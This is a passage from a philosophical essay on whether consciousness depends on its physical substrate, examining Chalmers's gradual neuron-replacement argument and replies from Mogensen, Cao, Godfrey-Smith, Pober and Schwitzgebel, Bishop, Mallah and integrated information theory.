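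On the second view, which Schwitzgebel calls the Luminous Penny View, being conscious is like having money. A person with one penny is almost as poor as someone with nothing, but she definitely has some money. Similarly, a visual field could shrink to a tiny gray dot, which would still be an experience until it disappeared. Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to find anything that would have so little experience. A lizard can see a great deal, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than a gray dot. He thinks that in something as complicated as a brain, we should expect either a large sudden change or the gradual arrival of much richer experience. If rich experience arrives gradually through cases where it is indeterminate whether the experience is present, those cases are the middle stretch that Mogensen describes.

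Borderline consciousness still seems impossible to imagine. Someone who tries to imagine being a borderline conscious snail ends up imagining either a dim experience or nothing. Schwitzgebel agrees, but he thinks it is unfair to demand that we imagine such a state before accepting that it is possible, since there isn't definitely anything it is like to be in it. He compares this to refusing to believe in a shade on the edge of green until someone produces a sample that is definitely green, and to a pupil rejecting imaginary numbers because nobody can count $3i$ sheep.

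I do not think this settles the matter for neuron replacement, because most of Schwitzgebel's examples involve differences in function.

A snail's nervous system does different things from a person's, whereas Joe differs from the original person only in material. His complaint that a sharp change would disconnect consciousness from the evidence for it also does little to help an opponent of substrate independence, since she already thinks that experience can vanish while behavior stays the same. She can still use his simpler point that a property has borderline cases if its basis does, since a mixture of neurons and chips is a borderline case of a brain.

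### Replacing the visual neurons first

The order in which the surgeon replaces neurons matters a great deal. If he replaces them at random, every part of the brain becomes a mixture of neurons and replacements at about the same rate. But if he starts with all the neurons that encode visual information and leaves the rest alone, someone who thinks that experience is brain activity would naturally say that Joe still hears the crowd and feels his headache but sees nothing. On this view, Joe would definitely be conscious, and he would say and believe that he sees bright red uniforms. This is a more extreme version of the mistake that Chalmers finds incredible, although Mogensen notes that patients with Anton syndrome make a very similar one.

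Chalmers's description is closer to this case than to random replacement, because his surgeon replaces larger and larger groups of neighboring neurons. So Mogensen can't dismiss this case as an unusual variant.

He responds with an assumption he calls *neural holism*, that the parts of the brain-wide pattern that encode sounds or pains produce experience only as parts of an overall pattern of brain activity that brings together information from many regions. On this assumption, if the overall pattern in Joe's head still counts as brain activity, he has the whole original experience, including the bright red. If it doesn't, he has no experience. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he hears or feels anything. There is no case in which he hears the crowd but fails to see the uniforms.

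Mogensen explains why this doesn't imply that people who go blind after damage to the visual cortex lose either all their experience or none of it. Their remaining brain regions take part in a brain-wide pattern that contains no visual information, and this different pattern comes with a different experience. In Joe's head, the overall pattern still contains the visual information because the chips supply it.

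Neural holism implies that silicon can contribute to a visual experience as long as enough of the surrounding brain is alive, a surprising result for people who doubt that silicon can support consciousness. If the visual areas are a small enough part of the brain, Joe's overall pattern definitely counts as brain activity, so he definitely sees bright red, although only chips encode the color. A person who thinks that chips merely pass on signals, and that each bit of experience needs its own living neurons, can't use this reply.

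Mogensen derives neural holism from *phenomenal holism*, a view about experience itself. A person's total experience at a given moment might include the sight of uniforms, some noise and a headache. According to phenomenal holism, each of these is conscious only because it belongs to some total experience. In Mogensen's version, the same headache can continue while the rest of the experience changes, but it can't exist without some total experience. Similarly, a sound wave can pass from air into water but can't exist without something to travel through. Neural holism follows if a total experience is a brain-wide pattern and each component of the experience is the part of the pattern that encodes it.

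The main argument for phenomenal holism is that it explains why a person's experiences at a given time come together in one experience. Chalmers accepts holism with some qualifications and defended it in a 2003 paper with Tim Bayne, so it is difficult for him in particular to reject Mogensen's assumption. Patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain may be a counterexample to holism, because their experiences may not belong to a single whole. One of them, known as P.S., picked out a snow shovel with his left hand to match a snow scene, but couldn't report the scene when he explained his choice. Mogensen replies that he needs holism only for minds that can report their experiences accurately, and these patients can't always do so.

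The neuroscientist Victor Lamme instead proposes that activity within a small region at the back of the brain can be a visual experience by itself. If he is right, holism is probably false, and Joe's vision could disappear while his hearing remained. But a person may be unable to report such local activity. Anyone who accepts Lamme's theory therefore has a reason to doubt the principle that Chalmers uses against Joe, which is that healthy people can always judge their experiences accurately. Block accepts a similar theory and rejects the principle.

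A defender of Chalmers would do best to reject holism for a reason that doesn't depend on theories like Lamme's. Geoffrey Lee (2014) has such an argument, and he thinks experience could have independently conscious parts even if it requires activity across the brain. Mogensen believes his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections, but he doesn't discuss them at length.

### Less experience instead of duller experience

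Nick Bostrom (2006) suggested another way for experience to decline without getting duller. On his view, Joe's experience has the same quality as the original person's, but there is less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. This differs from Mogensen's degrees of truth because, as Mogensen points out, "someone is in pain" is presumably no truer when two people are in pain than when one is.

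Mogensen argues that Bostrom's proposal doesn't defeat the fading argument, because it doesn't settle what happens at the end of the series. If reducing the quantity always preserves the quality, Robot has a vivid experience too, and Chalmers is right that Robot is conscious. If the quality stays the same until experience suddenly disappears at the last step, Chalmers has reasons for ruling that out, and Bostrom doesn't object to them.

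The second half of this objection is less convincing than the first. If the quantity of experience falls by the same amount with each chip, the last chip removes only one part in a hundred billion of the original quantity, so the quantity never jumps. The vivid quality does go from present to absent, but only because no experience is left to have it. Mogensen defends a very similar ending for the sentence about yellow socks. The more serious problem for Bostrom's proposal is explaining what half of an experience could be when there is only one subject to have it.

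### How much this weakens the argument

In a 2024 working paper, Mogensen said the greatest weakness of his response was its reliance on holism, and that he went back and forth on whether holism is true. He was confident that consciousness has vague boundaries. He wrote that he had exposed weaknesses in the fading argument but had certainly not refuted it. In the 2025 published version, he describes both holism and vague boundaries as plausible but controversial assumptions, and still thinks that Chalmers's supporters can reject holism without begging the question.

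So Chalmers's two options are not exhaustive as a matter of logic, because there is a consistent description of the series that fits neither. But a consistent description may still be improbable, and the person in the worked example above needs to know how much probability to give it. Suppose she is 80 percent confident that consciousness would have borderline cases if substrate dependence were true, and 50 percent confident in holism given that. Both assumptions then hold in 40 percent of her original 0.5 for dependence, which is 0.20. The argument leaves that 0.20 alone and reduces the remaining 0.30 to the 0.07 that she gives to sudden loss and unnoticed fading. Her probability for independence becomes

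$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.20 + 0.07} \approx 0.65.$$

If she were 10 percent confident in holism, the result would be about 0.82, and at 90 percent it would be about 0.54. Her view of borderline cases matters less than one might expect, because she could use Mogensen's second reply if she thought the boundary was sharp but hidden. That reply also requires holism, because otherwise the surgeon could replace the visual neurons first and produce a subject who is definitely conscious and definitely wrong about what he sees.

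## Whether a working replacement neuron is possible, and what follows if it is not

Joe can exist only if a chip can do everything that a neuron does for the rest of the brain. Chalmers supposes that it can, but several philosophers and neuroscientists think this is impossible. Their objection, as Godfrey-Smith puts it in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), is that the usual nonbiological candidates "will not do the same things" as living cells. Most of these critics don't claim that silicon lacks a special ingredient of experience.

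### What a neuron does besides firing

Chalmers's chip fits a simple picture of the neuron, in which the cell adds up its inputs and either fires or doesn't. Rosa Cao collects evidence against this picture in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022).

One of her examples is nitric oxide. Most chemical messengers cross a narrow gap between two neurons and attach to receptors on the far side. Nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes, so it spreads in all directions and reaches blood vessels and glial cells as well as neurons. It affects how connections between neurons change and where receptors end up. A chip with sensors only at the old connections would miss it. Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that a replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places.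 Chips deep inside a silicon region could exchange simulated gas, but those bordering tissue would have to absorb and release real nitric oxide.

Metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a cell alive, also affects signaling. Cells store energy in a molecule called ATP, which they can break down into adenosine, and both molecules also act as messengers. Caffeine keeps people awake mainly by blocking the receptors for adenosine. An engineer couldn't simply substitute a similar molecule. Cao notes that neurons also have receptors for guanosine, a close relative of adenosine, and that these have partly different effects. Seth describes research by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that neurons fire some spikes to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip wouldn't need this protection, but to send those spikes at the right moments, it would have to keep track of the build-up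 a real neuron would have had.

Timing also matters, because small differences in how long a signal takes can have large consequences later, and that time depends on the length of the fibers carrying it. When many neurons are active together, their currents add up to electric fields strong enough for electrodes on the scalp to detect. Seth lists such fields among the possible influences on neural activity. If the fields do have an influence, a chip that delivered the right message at every connection could still disturb neighboring neurons, because current would flow through it differently than through a neuron.

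Neurons also change through use. Godfrey-Smith cites experiments in which a neuron received the same stimulus repeatedly and responded differently each time. He thinks this variation helps make learning possible, whereas engineers design computers not to change just by running. Cao counts a cell's changes to itself among its outputs because they alter what it will do next. In the notation used at the start, the state $s_i$ of a neuron has to include the condition of tens of thousands of ion channels, the number and position of receptors, and the levels of many chemicals, as well as whether the neuron is firing.

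All these processes take place in a "molecular storm", a phrase Godfrey-Smith borrows from the biophysicist Peter Hoffmann. Water molecules strike each large molecule in a cell trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. A computer could in principle calculate much of this, but it would have to fit inside the skull and keep up with the surrounding cells. Cao points out that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a thousandth of a second takes an enormous amount of computing.

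Evolution also gives us a general reason to expect such entanglement, because it uses whatever works rather than deliberately separating software from hardware as engineers do. Seth gives the example of Adrian Thompson, who in the 1990s used a process modeled on natural selection to design circuits on reconfigurable silicon chips. Some of the circuits worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room.

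These findings make a working replacement much less likely than Chalmers's story suggests. They don't prove it impossible, because nobody knows how many of these effects make a lasting difference to what a person thinks or does. Metabolism's role in experience is also disputed. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that Godfrey-Smith's attempt to explain experience through living activity fails, largely because of how metabolism divides into modules.

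### How close the match has to be

Chalmers requires two functional isomorphs to match in enough detail to determine how they are disposed to behave. Godfrey-Smith replies that behavior can also be described in more or less detail. Two people may both be disposed to catch a ball, but one moves her hand twenty milliseconds sooner. Whether a chip could replace a neuron depends on whether such small differences count as differences in behavior.

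| What has to match | What could replace a neuron | What organizational invariance then claims |
|---|---|---|
| What the person says and does | any part of a system that produces the right behavior | more than Chalmers believes, since a very different inner organization would be enough |
| Which neurons fire, and roughly when | perhaps silicon | a great deal |
| Firing, diffusing chemicals and changes through use | perhaps only living cells, or something engineered to resemble them | something, but perhaps nothing about computer chips |
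| Every chemical effect | only the same kind of tissue | little more than that physical duplicates have the same experiences |

Describing the brain's organization at a coarse grain makes replacement easier, but the resulting system is less like the original person. Someone who doubts that the system is conscious can then point to a difference in organization, and organizational invariance no longer implies that she is wrong. At the finest grain she has no such difference to point to, but the principle then applies only to systems whose consciousness almost everyone already agrees about. Cao acknowledges that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes people towards the view that only biological creatures have minds.

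Chalmers can reasonably deny that a replacement chip must match a neuron in its finest details. If a neuron never responds in quite the same way twice, even a person's own brain doesn't match itself that exactly from one minute to the next. The chip would only need to stay within the neuron's normal range of variation, though it would also have to vary in the right way, since some of the variation contributes to learning.

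Seth describes a method that might help locate the right grain. Let $X_t$ be a coarse description of the brain at time $t$, such as which neurons are firing, and let $m_t$ be the finer details that it leaves out. The coarse description is *informationally closed* if the details don't improve predictions of its future:

$$P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t, m_t) = P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t).$$

Engineers design computers so that a program's current state and inputs are enough to predict its next state, which is why programmers can ignore the voltages. Nobody can assume that patterns of firing in a brain are closed in this way, but researchers can try to measure how nearly they are. If they turned out to be almost closed, a chip that matched only the firing would be good enough to preserve behavior. The measurement wouldn't show which level of detail matters for experience, though, because someone who thinks that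 experience depends on metabolism could accept that metabolism adds nothing to predictions of firing.

### If the chips are only nearly right

Godfrey-Smith thinks that as chips replace neurons, the workings of the patient's brain will change more and more, and the patient's behavior will change as a result. Suppose each chip adds a small random error and the errors accumulate. With $10^{11}$ chips, the typical total is $\sqrt{10^{11}}$, or about 316,000, times the error of one chip. If all the errors are in the same direction, the total is $10^{11}$ times the error of one chip. Real brains have mechanisms that would correct some errors and others that would amplify them, so nobody can say in advance how far the patient would drift.

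If Joe's functioning changes a lot as his neurons are replaced, the fading argument fails because its second premise, that every member of the series has the same organization, is false. His experience might then fade along with his functions, as it does when someone falls asleep, and Chalmers finds nothing odd in that.

However, this reply works only if the chips would change Joe substantially. Suppose they slow his reactions by a few milliseconds and slightly alter how he learns, but he remains attentive and sensible and still says that the uniforms are bright red. He isn't strictly an isomorph of the original person, but Chalmers's generalization about self-knowledge covers all rational conscious beings, so Joe would violate it just as badly if his experience had faded. The biological objection therefore answers the Joe case only if imperfect chips would damage his reasoning or change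 what he says about his experience. Otherwise the opponent still has to explain why he is mistaken about his experience, perhaps with Schwitzgebel's story about the introspection module.

### Impossible apparatus

Chalmers answers more directly that a technical obstacle, such as a lack of room for the chip, has no bearing on his principle. He adds that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems, even if not between neurons and silicon. Accepting organizational invariance for those pairs but denying it for all others would be arbitrary.

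Cao writes that her case is compatible with the principle, because she asks only whether anything else can have a brain's organization. She also observes that a brain's grayish-pink color isn't one of its functions, although probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. It would be silly to infer from this that consciousness depends on being pink, and it would also be silly to infer that it depends on being made of neurons, even if nothing else can do what neurons do.

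In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block distinguishes a causal role from its realizer, the mechanism that fills the role. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when hit, and different structures can fill it. Block thinks that the biological realizers of mental roles may matter to consciousness as well as the roles. This could be true even if a chip could fill a neuron's role perfectly, so evidence about nitric oxide neither supports nor undermines his view.

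Seth doubts that anyone can learn much about the actual world by imagining a situation that its laws forbid. Physicists do this all the time, however. Galileo reasoned about a ball on a perfectly smooth surface, which nobody can make. On a level floor, an object that starts sliding at speed $v$ travels a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures the friction. At three meters per second, it slides about 4.6 meters if $\mu$ is 0.1, 46 meters if $\mu$ is 0.01, and 460 meters if $\mu$ is 0.001. Nobody needs a frictionless floor to see where this is heading. The idealization is harmless because real floors can come closer and closer to it, and the quantity of interest can be measured all the way.

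James Clerk Maxwell's demon, from 1867, is a less reassuring case. The demon guards a tiny door between two containers of gas and lets only fast molecules through one way and only slow ones through the other. One container gets hotter and the other colder without any work, which contradicts the second law of thermodynamics. In 1912 Marian Smoluchowski considered replacing the demon with an automatic trapdoor. If the door is light enough for a single molecule to push open, collisions with other molecules will soon make it flap at random and let molecules through in both directions. The thought experiment had left out this random motion, which prevents the door from sorting the molecules.

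Idealizing the chip does little harm if the aim is to find out what Chalmers's principle implies, since he can add any neglected effect to the functional organization, as he does with glial cells. It is much more dangerous if the aim is to show that a silicon brain would be conscious, because the neglected chemistry may matter to consciousness. Engineers could build a series of better and better chips, like Galileo's smoother and smoother surfaces, and observe how closely the patients' reports approached normal. But Galileo could measure the motion his conclusion was about, while the engineers could measure only the reports, not consciousness itself.

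### A law with nothing to apply to

If no silicon isomorph of a person can exist, the claims that all such isomorphs are conscious and that all of them are unconscious are both trivially true, because neither could have a counterexample. The absence of isomorphs therefore wouldn't refute organizational invariance, but it would mean that silicon could never provide a test of it.

Physicists accept some laws whose conditions nothing strictly meets. Newton's first law says that a body with no force acting on it keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed, although gravity acts on every body in the universe. Physicists accept this law because it follows from a general relation between force and acceleration that they have tested on countless real bodies. Chalmers could cite real instances of organizational invariance too, since the molecules in a person's brain change while her experience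 seems to stay the same. But these instances are all living brains, so they are poor evidence about anything else.

A further difficulty arises if the laws of nature, and not just the limits of engineering, rule out a silicon isomorph. Chalmers's claim is about the actual laws, but asking what such an isomorph would experience then means imagining different laws, and it isn't obvious which ones should change. A dualist can imagine a different chemistry while keeping the laws that link organization to experience. It is harder for someone who thinks experience is a chemical process to change one without the other.

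The principle gives very little direct support to beliefs about actual machines. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of organizational invariance, and gives a particular machine one chance in a thousand of being an isomorph of a conscious being. If these are independent, the principle justifies a probability of at least

$$0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.0009$$

that the machine is conscious. The true figure may be much higher, since a machine could be conscious with an organization of its own, but the support for that has to come from elsewhere. What the principle does provide is a rebuttal. If it is true, nobody can dismiss a machine merely because it consists of silicon, and a skeptic has to point to something that the machine doesn't do.

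Feasibility matters more directly in the debate about whether people are living in a computer simulation. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that nobody should take this possibility seriously. Chalmers (2024) replies that two of Godfrey-Smith's objections are doubts about whether simulations of humanlike brains are feasible. Chalmers can't dismiss these doubts as merely practical, because the usual reason to suspect that one is simulated is that there may be a great many simulated people.

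### Aliens instead of chips

Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with the critics that the replacement argument fails, because duplicating humanlike function precisely in another material is probably impossible. They support the possibility of other kinds of consciousness in other materials with a separate argument:

1. Over its whole history, the observable universe contains at least a thousand behaviorally sophisticated species.
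2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.
4. So consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

A species is behaviorally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whether or not it has any experiences. A thousand such species would be few by astronomical standards, only one for every billion galaxies. In one survey that Pober and Schwitzgebel cite, the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilization per galaxy. Nobody has detected any, so the estimates depend on judgements about how easily life and intelligence evolve.

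Pober and Schwitzgebel support the second premise with chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins mostly from the same twenty amino acids, but there are about $10^{54}$ possible sets, and researchers have found thousands that seem to be as good as ours in some important respects. In the sulfuric acid clouds of Venus, silicon can form a much wider range of compounds than in water, so life in such a place might attach silicon to its carbon chains. But the chemists whom Pober and Schwitzgebel follow consider life based on chains of silicon itself almost certainly impossible.

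The third premise borrows from cosmologists, who assume that the Earth isn't in a special part of the universe unless they find evidence that it is. Under their Copernican Principle of Consciousness, Pober and Schwitzgebel likewise assume that humans have no special claim to consciousness among creatures that behave in sophisticated ways. If only 2 percent of sophisticated species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. They would be less lucky if 20 percent were conscious, which would mean at least two hundred conscious species. Pober and Schwitzgebel give two reasons to doubt that all two hundred would share our chemistry. A division between conscious and unconscious species should correspond to some important difference in what they can do, and supposing that our own chemistry is the special one would again violate the spirit of the Copernican principle.

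The selection effect that weakened the argument from carbon also applies here. If humans were a random choice from the sophisticated species, finding that they are conscious would be ten times as probable if 20 percent of those species are conscious as if 2 percent are. But if only members of conscious species can ask the question, the finding has a probability of 1 either way. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept a limit of this kind in astronomy. The Earth's surface is special in being able to support life, which is unsurprising because observers have to live somewhere that supports them. Consciousness may be special in the same way.

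They can answer that their principle is a default assumption, not a calculation of luck, and that nobody has given a reason to think that other sophisticated species lack experience. Their argument then depends mostly on the idea that consciousness shouldn't come and go without some difference in what creatures can do. This idea is a preference for simple laws, so it is open to the same doubts about simplicity as the functional law. An opponent who already thinks that material can matter by itself will not accept it.

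Even so, the alien argument is better evidence than the replacement case in some ways. It doesn't need an impossible chip or a premise about what Joe knows. Its first two premises are about the real universe, so astronomers could find evidence for or against them, whereas the replacement case is set up so that the patient's report can't count as evidence. Aliens who had evolved independently would also avoid the suspicion of mimicry that applies to a machine built to copy people. The evidence for the decisive third premise is no better, however, because meeting the aliens wouldn't reveal whether they had experiences.

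The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because Pober and Schwitzgebel count a substrate as substantially different if its basic chemical building blocks are different. A wet, warm-blooded alien with neurons made from unfamiliar amino acids would qualify. The aliens would also differ from humans in organization, so the argument doesn't isolate the effect of material. Someone could accept the argument and still think that replacing a person's neurons with perfect silicon copies would end her experience.

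Coauthors Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about consciousness in computers. Pober thinks people should assume that a material can't support consciousness until they have a reason to think it can, and that aliens with strange chemistries provide no such reason for present-day chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that anyone who accepts that consciousness doesn't require our chemistry has no good reason to exclude silicon in advance, provided it can support sufficiently sophisticated behavior.

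## Similar step-by-step cases that point elsewhere

If gradual replacement is a good way to find out what consciousness depends on, it should also give believable results when the replacements aren't chips. But similar series of small steps seem to show that a pile of paper or a recording has experiences. Defenders of substrate independence have to either accept such conclusions or explain why the method works for chips but not in these other cases.

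### From chips to a single clerk

Chalmers extends the argument from chips to homunculi and then to a single clerk with written records. That series includes a system much like Block's population of China, and a series that used valves would lead to Searle's water pipes. Chalmers accepts that all these systems would be conscious if they kept the brain's organization.

China has about 1.4 billion people and a brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, so each citizen would have to do the work of about seventy neurons. Suppose the clerk updates every neuron's record a thousand times for each second of the original person's life, and spends one second on each update. One second at the basketball game then takes him $10^{14}$ seconds, or about three million years.

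Someone may be surer that this system feels nothing than she is of any premise about Joe. She can then turn the argument around and conclude that a premise is false. How much this damages the case for chips depends on which premise she blames. Let $K$ be the premises that the two cases share, such as the one about self-knowledge, and let $O$ be the further premise that the clerk's records keep the brain's organization. Together they imply that the clerk's system is conscious. If she gives that conclusion a probability of 0.05, then

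$$P(K) \times P(O \mid K) \le 0.05.$$

If she is 90 percent confident in $O$ given $K$, her probability for $K$ can be at most about 0.06, and she should give up the argument about chips as well. To keep $K$ above 0.5, she has to give $O$ less than 0.1, so she has to be nearly sure that the paper fails to preserve the organization.

There is some reason to doubt $O$. Neurons act on one another, but one mark on the clerk's paper affects another only if he reads the first and writes the second. Chalmers calls the clerk "a sort of causal facilitator" and thinks the marks can still have the right organization. If one mark had been different, the clerk would have written different ones later. This is enough to give the marks the right organization only if causal organization consists of such facts about what would have happened.

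Chalmers points out that neurons seem just as unlikely as paper to produce experience. This shows that the feeling about paper could be wrong, but not that such feelings are usually wrong. A traffic jam also seems unlikely to produce experience, and presumably it doesn't.

### Deleting what never happens

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that what would have happened can't matter to experience. He builds on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and illustrates it with a simple machine borrowed from Alan Turing, a wheel that moves to the next of its three positions every second unless someone applies a brake.

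| | From position 1 | From position 2 | From position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake off | moves to 2 | moves to 3 | moves to 1 |
| Brake on | stays at 1 | stays at 2 | stays at 3 |

Suppose the wheel starts at position 1 and the brake stays off. Over six clock ticks, the wheel is at positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3, and it never uses the bottom row of the table. A car's mileage counter running from 1 to 6 can match it if we label readings 1 and 4 "position 1", readings 2 and 5 "position 2", and readings 3 and 6 "position 3". With suitable labels, a counter can match any program on any run whose input we know in advance. According to Putnam, any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, can do the same because its exact state is always changing.

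The usual reply is that the counter doesn't have the wheel's organization, because putting the brake on wouldn't have stopped the counter. Bishop answers with a series of changes modeled on the fading argument. A robot whose program copies the organization of a conscious being looks at a red square that never changes. An engineer deletes a branch of the program that the robot doesn't take, and the robot still goes through exactly the same states. The engineer repeats this until no branches remain and the robot runs through a fixed sequence of states, which a counter could match.

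Bishop finds it implausible that the robot's experience of red would change along the way, because the cause would be the loss of instructions it was never going to use. So if the robot was conscious at the start, the clockwork is conscious too, and so is every rock. Bishop concludes that functionalism is false, because it implies that far too many things have minds.

Mallah, in *The partial brain thought experiment*, describes a version in which new parts replay the activity of the old ones. Suppose an engineer records every state of every component of an artificial brain during one run. Component $i$ originally followed a rule $f_i$ that took account of the other components and the input. Its replacement follows the rule

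$$s_i(t+1) = r_i(t+1),$$

where $r_i$ is the list of recorded states. If the brain starts in the same state and receives the same input, both rules give the same results, but the new component ignores its neighbors. Once every component is like this, none of them affects any other, and the system is more like a film of a brain than a brain.

### Do the subject's beliefs disappear too?

Functional organization consists of rules like $f_i$, so each of these steps changes it. The final system isn't a functional isomorph of the original, so organizational invariance doesn't imply that it is conscious. If someone asked it a new question, it would continue the recorded conversation.

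But a defender of substrate independence who denies that the recording has experiences still has to explain what happens to the subject's experiences during the gradual change to a recording, just as opponents have to for gradual replacement by chips. Chalmers replies that the process would plausibly also destroy the subject's beliefs, because it gradually turns a mind that can respond to different circumstances into a "wind-up" system that can only do one thing. The fading argument relies on beliefs staying the same, so it doesn't apply here.

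Bishop objects that the robot could lose its sensitivity to its surroundings without its experience changing. If a fault made its camera always transmit a red square, the robot would stop responding to what was in front of it, but its program would run on the same data as before, so its experience should be the same too. Chalmers agrees that a blind person is conscious, but argues that a blind person's thoughts still respond to one another, unlike those of a system preprogrammed to go through one series of brain states. He admits that it is hard to see how unused possibilities could affect experience, but says the same is true of any physical property.

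Mallah finds a gap in the claim that the beliefs disappear. The surgeon could install replaying parts only in the visual areas and leave the areas that form beliefs untouched. The replaying parts would send the recorded signals to the rest of the brain, and the subject would believe that he saw bright red. If replaying parts can't support vision, he would still have this belief, but it would be false.

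### Brains with missing parts

Mallah's own thought experiment removes parts of the brain without replacing them. At the cut edges, the remaining tissue happens to receive exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent. He argues that as the brain gets smaller, consciousness can't vanish all at once and can't stay the same, so it must become more and more partial. For example, someone who has worked out that 23 plus 45 is 68 might, with some parts of the brain missing, add only the tens, thinking "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_" and feeling satisfied that the sum was finished.

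Mallah, a functionalist, uses partial consciousness to answer Bishop. He argues that a part that replays a recording contributes nothing to the computation, so a brain with such parts is equivalent to a brain with holes in it. On this view, the subject gradually loses his experience, and the recording at the end has none.

Mallah recognizes that Chalmers's opponents can give the same answer about chips. They can say that only the living part of a half-silicon brain is conscious, and that its experience becomes more partial as chips replace more neurons. The table shows the simplest version of each view for a subject whose visual areas have changed while the rest of his brain remains alive.

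| What supplies the visual signals | What he judges | Does he see red if living tissue is necessary? | Does he see red if the right organization is enough and necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living neurons | "I see bright red" | yes | yes |
| Chips that respond as neurons would | "I see bright red" | no | yes |
| A recording | "I see bright red" | no | no |

The rest of the brain receives the same signals in every row, so the subject always reaches the same judgement. Someone who defends substrate independence but denies that recordings have experiences accepts, in the bottom row, the kind of mistake that was supposed to make Joe's case implausible.

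Chalmers can reply that the man with the recording has a functional defect, since the man would keep reporting red if the player changed into a green shirt. Chalmers's generalization about self-knowledge excludes people with such defects, and Joe has none. But the man reasons as well as Joe and attends just as carefully, so his case makes it harder to insist that it is incredible in itself for a rational person to be massively mistaken. Chalmers can still claim that only a functional defect could cause such an error, but that is close to what the two sides disagree about.

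This weakens the fading argument, but anyone who has already accepted Schwitzgebel's account of the introspection module shouldn't treat it as weakening the argument further, because the error has the same explanation in both cases.

Mallah also claims the argument has no force against a dualist, who can copy Chalmers's reply and say that chips gradually destroy a person's beliefs while preserving behavior. This claim is too strong. A recording removes the subject's ability to respond to new circumstances, which is a reason to think he loses his beliefs. Chips preserve that ability, so the dualist needs a different reason to think they destroy beliefs.

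### A theory that accepts fading

Integrated information theory, whose main author is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that experience would fade during some replacements. It identifies consciousness with a quantity called $\Phi$ (phi), which measures how much information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, explain that theorists consider the different ways of cutting a system into parts and choose the cut that loses the least information. In outline,

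$$\Phi = \min_{P} \, L(P),$$

where $L(P)$ is the information lost by cut $P$. A digital camera's light sensors hardly affect one another, so cutting it up loses almost nothing. A brain is full of feedback loops, so any way of dividing it loses a great deal.

In a computer, each transistor depends directly on only a few others. Shanahan (2015) reports in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* that Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch therefore expect a computer to have very low $\Phi$ whatever program it runs. They conclude that a computer simulating every neuron in a brain would experience nothing.

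The theory doesn't rule out silicon, since its concepts apply to chips as well as to cells, as Moon and Pae note. If each chip acted physically on its neighbors as a neuron does, the finished silicon brain might well have high $\Phi$. Shanahan has to change the operation to make the theory predict fading. In this version, tiny robots at each neuron send its incoming signals to a computer outside the head, which simulates the neuron and, increasingly, the connections between neurons. $\Phi$ falls as the physical feedback loops disappear. This computer is more like the clerk than like a brain made of chips, so someone who holds the theory can consistently accept the chip case while rejecting the clerk case.

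She may also be able to agree with Block about China. On this theory, a system isn't conscious if some part of it has a higher $\Phi$, and each citizen's brain presumably has a higher $\Phi$ than the whole nation. But Moon and Pae think the theory lacks a principled way to choose between a large system and a small one that tie for the highest value.

### Tononi's twin

Shanahan imagines that Tononi undergoes the operation without knowing it. The resulting person, Twin Tononi, still promotes the theory and insists he is conscious. Someone shows him a scan of his head. He can disbelieve the scan, stop claiming to be conscious, or stop claiming that simulated brains feel nothing. Shanahan thinks Twin Tononi would withdraw his claim about simulated brains, and that the real Tononi would have to call him a zombie.

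The twin's change of mind isn't evidence that he has experiences, though. If the real Tononi believed a convincing fake scan, he would withdraw the same claim for the same reasons, even if his theory were true. The twin withdraws it whether or not he feels anything, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

In a variation, someone tortures the twin and then switches the biological brain back on, with the twin's memories. If the theory is right, nobody felt the torture, and Tononi should conclude that his memories of it are false. Shanahan then offers him \$10,000 to go through it again and have the memories erased before the switch back. Shanahan predicts that even a poor and dedicated believer in the theory would refuse. But refusing may be only a sensible precaution. Someone who would demand \$5 million for real torture that she would forget should refuse \$10,000 if she thinks there is more than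 a 1 in 500 chance that the twin feels pain.

A more serious objection is that $\Phi$ doesn't help cause what people say about their consciousness. Shanahan describes a machine that calculates its own $\Phi$ and announces whether it is conscious. If engineers replaced its parts with digital ones that did the same work, it would correctly announce that it was no longer conscious. People don't learn that they are conscious this way, so he sees no reason why Tononi should be more entitled than the twin to be confident that he is conscious. Moon and Pae add that if an unconscious system could do everything people do, it is unclear what advantage consciousness gave the animals that evolved it. These objections are forms of the coincidence argument, and a supporter of the theory can give some of the same replies.

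### Can a theory overrule the intuition?

A well-supported theory could justify rejecting the intuition that nobody could be as wrong as Joe. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves, but astronomers now measure effects that wouldn't exist if it stood still.

Integrated information theory doesn't have comparable support for its claim that simulated brains feel nothing. Shanahan thinks the theory contains a useful scientific idea with applications in medicine. But researchers test such ideas on living brains, where physical feedback and functional organization occur together. A rival theory that tied consciousness to feedback, whether physical or simulated, would predict the same results in patients, so those results would give no reason to prefer integrated information theory.

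### An idealist reply

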